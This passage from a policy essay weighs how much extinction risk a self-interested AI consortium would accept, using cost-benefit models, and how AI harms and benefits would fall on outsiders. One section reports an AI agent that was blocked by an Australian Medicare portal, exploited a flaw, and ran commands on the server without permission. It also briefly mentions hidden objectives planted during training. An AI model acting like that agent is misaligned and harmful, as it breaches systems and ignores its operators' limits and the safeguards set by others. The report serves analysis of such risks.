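An extinction-level catastrophe would kill everyone, including the consortium's own citizens and the leaders who took the risk. Member governments want their citizens to live, and they cannot protect them from extinction without protecting everyone else too. It therefore seems that even a consortium that cared nothing for outsiders would be as careful as the world would want.

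The premises are reasonable, but they show only that the members have a motive to be careful. How much risk the members would accept also depends on what they would give up by stopping.

Part of the conclusion holds. An outsider loses no more in an extinction than a citizen of a member state does. If both would also gain equally from a successful system, the members' benefit-to-loss ratio is 1, and they would stop where everyone now alive would want them to.

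### What citizens' lives are worth in a government's budget

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, ask how much a government should do to prevent catastrophes for its own citizens' sake. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which include a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Assuming these risks are independent, they calculate at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills 5 billion people or more. That is about 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. Such an event would kill at least five people in nine, so they put the average American's risk of dying in one during the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

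Shulman and Thornley then estimate the price of a package of precautions that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, measures against nuclear war, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To compare the two, they use the value of a statistical life, the money value of preventing one expected death, which government agencies infer from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation used for 2021 was about $7 million. The calculation has three steps:

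- A cut of 0.1 points, multiplied by a five-in-nine chance of death and 330 million Americans, saves about 181,500 expected lives.
- At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it by 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of that benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. The package is therefore worth buying even for a government that ignores foreigners and the unborn. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%), the benefit is about $8 trillion, or 20 times the cost. The size of the cut is their own judgement, and they acknowledge that defending it fully would require more detail.

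In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, Ord points out that Britain has a fifth as many people as the United States and that its government values a life at about a fifth as much, so the benefit to Britain is about 25 times smaller. Even the $8 trillion benefit would shrink to about $320 billion, less than the package costs. Ord also argues that governments should test each part of the package separately, because if the whole only just passes, as it does under the cautious assumptions, its least effective parts probably fail. Thornley answers that those assumptions understate the benefits, and that smaller countries could join a coalition to share the cost.

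Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, it is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for several countries that share the cost, because each new country adds its citizens' lives to the benefits while the total cost stays the same. A consortium would be a coalition of this kind. Its members would already have an international agreement, which Ord warns is notoriously hard to reach.

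In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) reaches even larger sums for AI alone. He notes that if a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year. His main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years. It also assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of that risk, and that no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%. When Jones draws the uncertain values at random from wide ranges, the best level averages above 8%, although some combinations of low risk and ineffective spending justify no spending.

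These figures give no weight to future generations. Klement's *Preventing the terminator scenario* reports that the best level of spending in Jones's model rises to 29.5% of GDP a year if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. In this example, self-interest alone justifies a little over half the spending that would be justified if people had even this limited concern for their descendants.

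Shulman and Thornley think that the remaining difference in safety would be small. A government that considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad would spend much more on precautions, such as sealed underground colonies whose residents could rebuild civilization. But the most effective precautions already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, and each additional one adds less safety.

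That argument is about buying protection, but a consortium at a danger threshold would have to decide whether to give up or postpone a valuable technology. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that very cautious regulation could deprive present citizens of cures and better goods. The more the members valued those benefits, the less concern for their own survival would restrain them.

### When stopping means giving up growth

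In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Jones calls such risk figures made up and uses them only to show the tradeoff. A year of life in the United States is now worth about six times a year's consumption. Another year of AI therefore brings an expected loss of 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and a gain of 10%. As people grow richer, they value a year of life more highly relative to their consumption. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

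How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, and society should use AI for 40 years. By then consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. When γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%, and when γ is 3, it should stop at a total risk of 2%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all in any of these cases.

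The difference arises because welfare has a ceiling when γ is above 1. In Jones's equations with γ = 2, an average American's welfare is 6 on a scale where death is 0, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. People this close to the ceiling have little reason to risk their lives for more consumption.

Longer lives have no such ceiling. Jones examines them in a second model, where society takes a single risk when it adopts AI and must otherwise do without the technology. In some versions AI also halves the death rate, so that life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200. The highest acceptable risks are:

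| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving the death rate justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. A consortium that expected only economic growth from AI might therefore be very cautious for its own citizens' sake, but it could become much less cautious if it came to expect medical breakthroughs.

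The result in Jones's first model depends on income but not on population size, which multiplies the gains and losses alike. With γ = 2, Jones's equations imply that a country where people consume half as much as Americans would accept a total risk of about 11%, compared with 4% for the United States. The citizens of a rich consortium might therefore want to stop earlier than many poor outsiders would, if the growth also reached those outsiders.

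Counting future people more heavily does not always make Jones's society more careful. As future people count for more, the acceptable risk falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but it can rise above 90% if AI also lengthens lives, because later generations would live longer too. In this model, society's only alternative to accepting the risk is to give up AI for good. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow a pause, and an August 2025 correction to its code showed that pausing first is best for some parameter values.

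Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He recognises that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. A government that cared only about each living citizen's chance of survival would have no reason to consider it worse.

### The case for accepting very high risks

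*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the hope of longer lives much further. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and AI far more capable than humans might be able to cure ageing and most diseases. He adopts a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, and he considers only people who already exist.

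His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to about 0.07%, roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country today. Life expectancy is then 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching increases life expectancy when:

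(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which gives x < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

Our decision rule gives the same answer. The living stand to gain 1,360 years of life or lose 40, a ratio of 34 to 1, so they can accept a risk of catastrophe of up to about 97%. This result depends heavily on the assumed gain. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then considers the case where people can wait while safety research lowers the risk. When the risk is already low, they usually do best to launch at once. When it is higher, the best delay is typically a few years, and only extreme risk combined with almost no progress on safety justifies never launching. The best delay is longest when safety progress is moderate, because very rapid progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes waiting nearly useless. People who dislike gambling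 with their remaining years would wait somewhat longer.

In a more detailed version, safety work goes fastest just after developers have built a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom supposes that this burst lasts weeks or months and that progress remains fast for about another year before slowing. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It closely resembles MacAskill's plan to speed up development in return for more control over when to stop.

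Bostrom also considers safety tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. With such tests, decision-makers should not fix a launch date in advance but should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. Here too, a selfish consortium would have reason to pause while it learned more about the danger.

A consortium that considered only its members' survival might still end the pause too soon for future generations. Suppose the risk has fallen to 1%, and one more year of work would remove it completely. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year before the launch. By his equations, each living person can then expect 1,386 years of life if the launch goes ahead at once and 1,366 if everyone waits, so the living would choose to launch.

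But the assumed death rate makes short delays look more harmful than they are. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76% of the world's population dies each year, less than a third of the rate in the model. At the actual rate, waiting is the better choice, giving about 1,390 years. If the risk were 0.5%, though, launching would again be better for the living, by nearly three years each.

Now suppose extinction would also prevent 14,000 years of future life for every person alive today, and a year's delay would not harm future people. Removing a 0.5% risk of extinction would then give future generations an expected 70 years of life per person alive today. A decision-maker that would launch if it counted only the living would wait if it also counted future people. The 14,000-year figure is invented, but extinction would prevent far more life than that if humanity could otherwise have survived for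 many thousands of years.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom acknowledges that counting possible future generations could give different answers, and leaves that analysis for later work. He also sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would benefit more than others. Nobody controls the timing of AI as completely as his models suppose, and he warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes. For these reasons, he says his analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy.

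The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, considers these caveats inadequate. He points out that some of Bostrom's calculations recommend launching immediately even when the risk of disaster is 95%. He accuses Bostrom of promoting reckless conclusions while giving himself a way to disown them, and he fears that policymakers will take them literally.

Häggström also doubts that the models reflect what people want. He suspects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for the chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey to support this. Bostrom's later models include some aversion to risk, and he says that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. But his models leave out people's concern for those who will live after them. Häggström says that he cares about future generations, and if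 enough citizens of member states did too, their governments might stop earlier than a calculation of life expectancy would suggest.

Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. Even if the gamble increased everyone's life expectancy, a consortium of nine states would be taking it on behalf of billions of people who had no say.

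### The same death but different gains

The members' own survival is an even weaker safeguard if they would gain more than everyone else, because they would then accept a higher risk of the same catastrophe. Suppose a successful system gave citizens of MacAskill's nine founding states a life expectancy of 1,400 years, but gave outsiders only enough new medicine to raise theirs from 40 years to 60. By Bostrom's formula, the members could accept a 97% risk of extinction and the outsiders only 33%. A decision-maker that counted everyone now alive equally could accept about 78%.

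Measuring losses in money could make this kind of difference harder to see. People with higher incomes can pay more to reduce their risk of death, so a cost-benefit analysis that values lives by income counts a rich person's death as a larger loss. If it valued each life in proportion to a country's output per person, the nine founding states would bear about 44% of the loss from extinction, although they have only 9% of the world's people. If they also received 44% of the benefits, the ratio of their share of the benefits to their share of the loss would be 1, compared with nearly 5 when all lives count equally.

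The consortium's members would still have the same gains and losses as before and would accept the same risk. The ratio would fall, and the consortium would appear as cautious as the whole world would want, only because the calculation gave an outsider's life less than a seventh of the weight of a member's.

Fear of extinction can lead a selfish consortium to protect living outsiders as much as its own citizens, but the limit it sets on risk will be right for both groups only if they also benefit equally from AI. This fear also protects future generations, but only as far as living people choose to protect themselves. Members would lose this reason for caution if they expected to survive a catastrophe that killed mainly other people.

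## Which AI harms short of extinction would fall mainly on outsiders?

A sub-extinction catastrophe is a very large harm that leaves survivors, and it can hit some states much harder than others. To see whether a harm would fall mainly on outsiders, we can compare it with one that strikes at random. If the members were MacAskill's nine founding states, outsiders would suffer about 91% of the deaths from a random harm, or 56% of the economic damage. A harm skews towards outsiders if their share is larger than these figures. Their share depends on each state's exposure (how much it has that the harm can reach) and resilience (how well it can limit the damage and recover). Rich states usually have more of both, so it is hard to guess which way a harm will skew.

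Direct measurements of who bears these harms are scarce. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, but doesn't estimate how the damage would be split between countries. For those harms, we have to reason from differences in countries' defences and health systems.

### Cyberattacks and runaway agents

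AI systems help attackers find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that in one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair flaws first, but a repair protects only the organisations that install it. Attackers can study a flaw once it becomes public. Defence Connect's *AI is ‘rapidly transforming’ cyber security risk, Five Eyes agencies warn* reports the agencies' warning that AI is shortening the time attackers need to exploit such flaws.

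AI cyberattacks should hurt states with old systems and few security staff. An advisory under Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework warns that frontier AI makes known flaws, outdated systems and careless security more dangerous. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reports that the advisory also tells government agencies they can stay protected without the most advanced models. If so, a state outside the consortium could defend itself without the consortium's best systems, provided it could pay for staff and upgrades. But the advice concerns the AI systems of 2026 and may not hold for attacks by a system beyond a danger threshold.

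Rich countries have more digital systems to attack. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists seven large data breaches at Australian companies since 2022. The largest was at the electronic-prescription company MediSecure, and that kind of breach can't happen in a country that still writes its prescriptions on paper. It exposed information about 12.9 million people, nearly half of Australia's population, and eventually forced the company into administration.

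Outsiders' share of the losses from an attack that disables computers depends on how quickly each country recovers as well as how much it relies on computers. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the attack stops everything that depends on computers, which is 60% of output in the nine founding states and 30% elsewhere. If every country needs four weeks to recover, outsiders bear about 39% of the lost output, well below their 56% share of the world economy. If the founding states recover in two weeks and the others need eight, the outsiders' share rises to 72%.

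*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, quotes one anonymous participant who expects attacks by AI agents to be big but probably recoverable for those who prepare. Another participant thinks attacks on civil-society groups do more harm than attacks on other organisations, because these groups support the world's most vulnerable people and hold their personal data. Both are individual opinions, but they suggest that the worst damage may occur where preparation is poor, including within rich countries.

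An AI agent acting outside its operators' control might do its first damage in member states. Bengio and colleagues explain that the severity would depend partly on how important the systems around the agent are and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing, for example, has more opportunity to copy itself than a customer-service chatbot. States that let AI run their power grids and banks would be the most exposed, and the largest data centres are mostly in the United States and other rich countries. Those countries could also switch the data centres off, and a country outside the consortium whose hospitals relied on them would lose the service without having any say.

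Some dangers start everywhere at once because computers around the world run the same software. In October 2026, Australian agencies took several government websites offline for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Any country that used the affected software had to repair the same flaws, and the slowest to do so would have stayed open to attack the longest.

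### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish on its own. Four months later, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website without any human telling it to.

OpenAI's researchers had asked an internal model to find information about public spending on medicine. The model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents the government later gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

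The portal repeatedly blocked the agent's requests, but the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", as Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said in *Press conference* (2026). It found a flaw that let it run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It used this flaw to read parts of internal program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file.

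OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of earlier training and evaluation runs and had recorded the break-in by 12 August. The company told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, on 10 September by emailing an address the public uses to report security problems. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI caused most of the delay, but Australian officials added to it.

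The known harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. Officials said the portal held only aggregate medical statistics, according to BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal*. They also said the agent had visited three other government websites, only to read public information. Albanese later described the direct implications as minor. The immediate burden fell on the Australian state, whose staff had to investigate the breach, repair the portal and check whether the agent had reached anything else.

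Albanese complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the delay and the way the company had reported the breach. He set up a taskforce for a rapid review and referred the incident to a parliamentary committee on AI. On 10 November, his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, as Information Age reports. It plans to create an AI safety regulator that can fine companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. It will also consider a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons.

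None of these rules existed in June. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that reporting was still voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australian police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

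Australia would be a founding member of MacAskill's consortium, but here it was an outsider to a project run by an American company. It had no say over how OpenAI tested the model and no right to prompt notice. It was still much better placed than most outsiders would be, because its prime minister could raise the matter directly with the head of the company and its intelligence agencies could examine the server. Even so, the government learned of the break-in only because OpenAI chose to report it. A poorer state might have had no means of checking the company's account.

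The incident is weak evidence about who would suffer most in a catastrophe. The victim was a rich country with many public services online, which fits the view that such countries are more exposed. The incident is better evidence that a developer can cause harm across a border and then control how soon the victim finds out.

### Engineered disease

AI systems can help people carry out laboratory work that once required experts. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. They are uncertain how much such help increases the danger, because an attacker still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. If someone released an engineered disease that spread easily between people, it would probably cross every border, but it would not kill at the same rate everywhere.

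The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 gives some idea of how deaths from a future pandemic would be distributed. In a 2006 article in the *Lancet*, Christopher Murray and colleagues used death records from 1918–20 to estimate that a similar disease would kill about 62 million people in the population of 2004, with 96% of the deaths in developing countries. Death rates in 1918–20 had varied more than thirtyfold between countries, and income explained much of the difference.

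Covid-19 deaths followed a less simple pattern. The World Health Organization estimated in 2022 that the pandemic had caused 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths beyond the number expected in normal years) during 2020 and 2021. High-income countries had 15% of them, close to their share of the world's population. Lower-middle-income countries had 53%, more than their share, but the poorest countries had only 4%, less than theirs. The poorest countries have incomplete death records, but they also have young populations, and Covid mainly killed older people. An engineered disease that killed young adults, as the 1918 influenza did, would probably kill more people there.

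Outsiders' losses would also depend on which defences the consortium chose. Screening synthetic DNA orders, a safeguard that Bengio and colleagues describe, makes an attack harder to prepare and so protects people everywhere. Vaccines and antiviral drugs protect only those who receive them, and rich countries bought most of the early vaccine supply during the Covid pandemic. A consortium with powerful AI might develop a vaccine quickly and treat its own citizens first. It would then have less to fear from an outbreak and, under the earlier decision rule, would accept a higher risk of causing one.

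### Lost exports and tax revenue

AI appears likely to affect a larger share of jobs in member countries than elsewhere, though it would not necessarily eliminate those jobs. About 60% of jobs in advanced economies involve many tasks that AI could perform or assist with, compared with about 40% in emerging economies and 26% in low-income countries, according to a 2024 study by economists at the International Monetary Fund that Bengio and colleagues cite. The study also suggests that AI could make workers more productive in about half of the affected jobs in advanced economies.

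The loss of trade would fall more heavily on outsiders. Countries such as India and the Philippines sell software work and call-centre services to foreign companies, and AI could make it cheaper for those companies to automate the work at home. Suppose a company in a member state pays a foreign call centre $100 million a year and then replaces it with an AI service that costs $30 million. The company saves $70 million, and the other $30 million goes to an AI developer in the member state, whose government could tax the developer. The country that hosted the call centre loses $100 million in export income. If its government had collected a fifth of that in taxes on wages and profits, it would have $20 million less to help the workers who lost their jobs.

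The early evidence on jobs is mixed. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear effect of AI on total employment, though other research found fewer jobs for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. On online freelance platforms, demand for skills that AI could easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply after ChatGPT appeared, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Freelancers often work for clients abroad, so some of the lost work had presumably earned export income. These platforms are still weak evidence of what would happen to a national call-centre industry.

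The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) expects the gap between countries to grow unless strong policies prevent it. Its report *The Next Great Divergence* (2025) warns that many countries are slow to adopt AI but highly vulnerable to disruption from it. UNDP reports that two in three people in some rich economies already use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. Yet nearly 70% of AI's 1.2 billion users live in developing countries, so many outsiders already benefit from it. Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, is cautious about all such forecasts and recalls in the report (Schellekens, 2025) Thomas Edison's confident prediction that films would make books obsolete.

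Unlike a pandemic or a runaway agent, this harm would occur when AI worked as intended, so it would reduce outsiders' share of the benefits rather than increase their share of the losses from a catastrophe. If outsiders became poorer on balance, the members would receive more than 100% of the world's net gain. If the members' share rose from 80% to 120% in the earlier example, their benefit-to-loss ratio would rise from 4 to 6, and they would accept a 40% risk.

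### Military and economic coercion

A state that controls the strongest AI systems could use them to break into another state's networks or plan a military campaign. It could also threaten to cut off AI services that the other state's companies and hospitals depend on. Consortium members would have less reason to prevent this harm than any of the other harms, because they might inflict it themselves and would gain from the concessions they extracted.

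The chip restrictions in *MAGIC* and the decisive lead that MacAskill wants would both give members some of this power. They are meant to prevent a dangerous race, but members could also use that power in disputes over trade or territory.

Some governments are already trying to reduce their dependence on foreign AI. HeadTopics' *Australia AI Security Review Mandates Incident Reporting and Local Datacenters* reports that Australia wants leading AI companies to build data centres on its soil, which could keep their systems available during a diplomatic rupture. South Korea and India are developing their own advanced models. A local data centre would give only partial protection if a foreign company still controlled the model and its updates. Few poor countries could afford to train a competitive model.

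Coercion could also begin inside the consortium. Bengio and colleagues describe a concern that someone might tamper with a model during training to give it hidden objectives, which could let a small group covertly influence a very capable system's behavior. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but they disagree about whether good security would prevent such tampering in practice. If a group inside a member government took control this way, that country's own citizens might be its first victims. Smaller members would also have reason to worry about the United States, because it would hold most of the votes.

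The table compares outsiders' likely share of each harm with the share they would bear if it struck at random.

| Harm | Direction of the skew | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Unclear: members have more to attack, but many outsiders would recover more slowly | Weak: official warnings and records of breaches, with no comparison between states |
| Runaway agents | Towards members at first, perhaps towards outsiders later | Very weak: mostly reasoning, plus one minor incident in a rich country |
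| Engineered pandemic | Towards outsiders, though not always the poorest | Moderate for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones |
| Job losses within each country | Towards members | Moderate on which jobs are exposed, mixed on actual losses |
| Lost service exports and tax revenue | Towards outsiders | Weak: forecasts and early data from freelance platforms |
| Coercion by members | Strongly towards outsiders, unless a group inside the consortium seizes control | Weak: arguments about incentives and dependence |

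## Would the benefits stay with the members?

In the main example, the members accepted a 30.8% risk because they received 80% of the benefits and bore 20% of the losses. Their share of the losses varies with the kind of catastrophe. The 80% share of the benefits was an assumption, and it would be much too high if AI's benefits spread abroad as readily as those of most earlier technologies.

### How little innovators usually keep

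The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost all of the rest went to other people, largely through lower prices.

Nordhaus looked for profits above the normal return on investment and risk. A company that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving by holding its price, unless competitors force the price down. After-tax profits on American corporate capital averaged 5.9% a year over four decades, very close to the cost of capital, and Nordhaus attributed only about 0.2 percentage points of that return to innovation. If companies had usually kept such savings, decades of rising productivity would have pushed profits far above the cost of capital.

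He estimated that an innovator captures about 7% of the gain in the first year. That income then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and competitors copy or improve on the product, while the gain to society continues. If we discount future amounts by about 9% a year, the innovator receives roughly 2.2% of the total gain.

This figure is an average for one country, and industries differ widely. NBER notes that drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains. The low figure also depends on competitors being free to copy, which a consortium would forbid at the frontier. If a monopoly kept half of the gain in the first year and its income shrank by only 5% a year, the same calculation would give it 32% of the total value.

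A country also gains more than its companies' profits, because its citizens are customers too. Suppose all the innovating companies belong to MacAskill's nine founding states, and customers there receive 44% of the value the companies don't keep, matching those states' share of world output. If the companies keep 2.2% of the total value, the members receive about 45% of the benefits. If the companies keep 32%, the members receive 62%. The companies would have to keep 64% for the members to receive 80%.

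The historical record therefore suggests that members would keep less than 80% of ordinary commercial benefits. But even a 45% share could make them too willing to take risks if, as in the earlier example, they bore only about 9% of the deaths.

### Cures that arrive late

Software should spread especially easily. Once a developer has trained a model, copying it costs almost nothing, although running each copy still takes chips and electricity. In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers find that the social benefits of innovation in general are many times its costs, even on conservative assumptions. Their estimate covers society as a whole and doesn't measure how soon people in other countries share in the gain.

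Medical discoveries can take years to reach poor countries. From 1996, combination drug treatment for HIV greatly improved patients' chances of survival in rich countries, but it cost more than $10,000 a year per person. In 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for about $350 a year, but most African patients waited several more years for treatment. A drug designed by AI could spread just as slowly. Other manufacturers might find the formula easy to copy, but they would need permission, factories and customers who could pay.

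Covid-19 vaccines reached poor countries sooner than the HIV drugs had, but still very unevenly. In April 2021 the head of the World Health Organization, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, reported where the first 700 million doses had been given. High-income and upper-middle-income countries, with about half the world's people, accounted for more than 87% of them. Lower-middle-income countries accounted for about 12%, and low-income countries, with about 9% of the world's people, for only 0.2%. At the end of the year, roughly three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries, according to Our World in Data.

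Governments put their own citizens first while Covid-19 vaccines were scarce. India held back exports for much of 2021, although poorer countries had been counting on its factories. Wealthy countries sometimes had to wait too. In March 2021 Italy used a European Union rule to block a shipment of about 250,000 doses to Australia. Supplies later became plentiful, so the vaccine record is better evidence of how a new technology's benefits are shared in its first year or two than over its lifetime. A consortium's most capable models could also be scarce at first, because every use would occupy chips that someone else wanted.

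### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and the company disabled both models for all customers to comply. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

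Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of them lifted, to a smaller group. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. It argued that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could do the same things.

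The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but British users lost access along with everyone else. The European Union negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it access to Mythos, then lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The order excluded citizens of eight of MacAskill's nine founding states as foreigners.

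On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5, starting with a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, puts their number at more than 100. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that foreign governments still did not know when they would get access, and that European officials complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

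The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, tell the US government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, as The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5 available worldwide again the next day, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

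The controls lasted 18 days, Americans also lost the models at first, and Anthropic's other models remained available. The government's stated motive was security, so the case is weak evidence that members would try to keep AI's commercial benefits for themselves. The case is better evidence that a government can cut foreigners off within hours and then give its own organisations access first. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the order confirmed European fears and set off efforts to build AI that Washington could not switch off.

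### Chips, profits and military power

American controls on chips have lasted much longer than the order against Fable 5. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. A Brazilian company might therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in the same city buys chips without one.

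The rule also restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, because the government wants to stop buyers from getting round its existing controls. The government still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The new rule cancels most of a 2025 scheme for worldwide licensing, including its export category for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders can therefore expect to buy a good deal of American AI, though Washington can change the terms.

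Profits go to the owners, no matter where the customers live. In Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15%. Companies, individuals and other governments could buy another 23%, which would mostly benefit those that already had money to invest.

Military advantage is harder to share, because it means being stronger than someone else. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the US National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. If AI made the members more powerful by making outsiders less secure, the world as a whole might gain nothing, but the members would still count their added power as a benefit.

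Power could therefore give the members most of the benefit even if AI's products spread widely. Suppose they receive 45% of the ordinary benefits and also gain power worth another 35% of those benefits, all at the outsiders' expense. The total benefit is unchanged, but the members now have 80% of it and the outsiders 20%.

### What outsiders would receive

Under MacAskill's plan, all countries that agreed not to train frontier models would get a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and the right to trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade, so the offer is partly a way of enforcing the monopoly.

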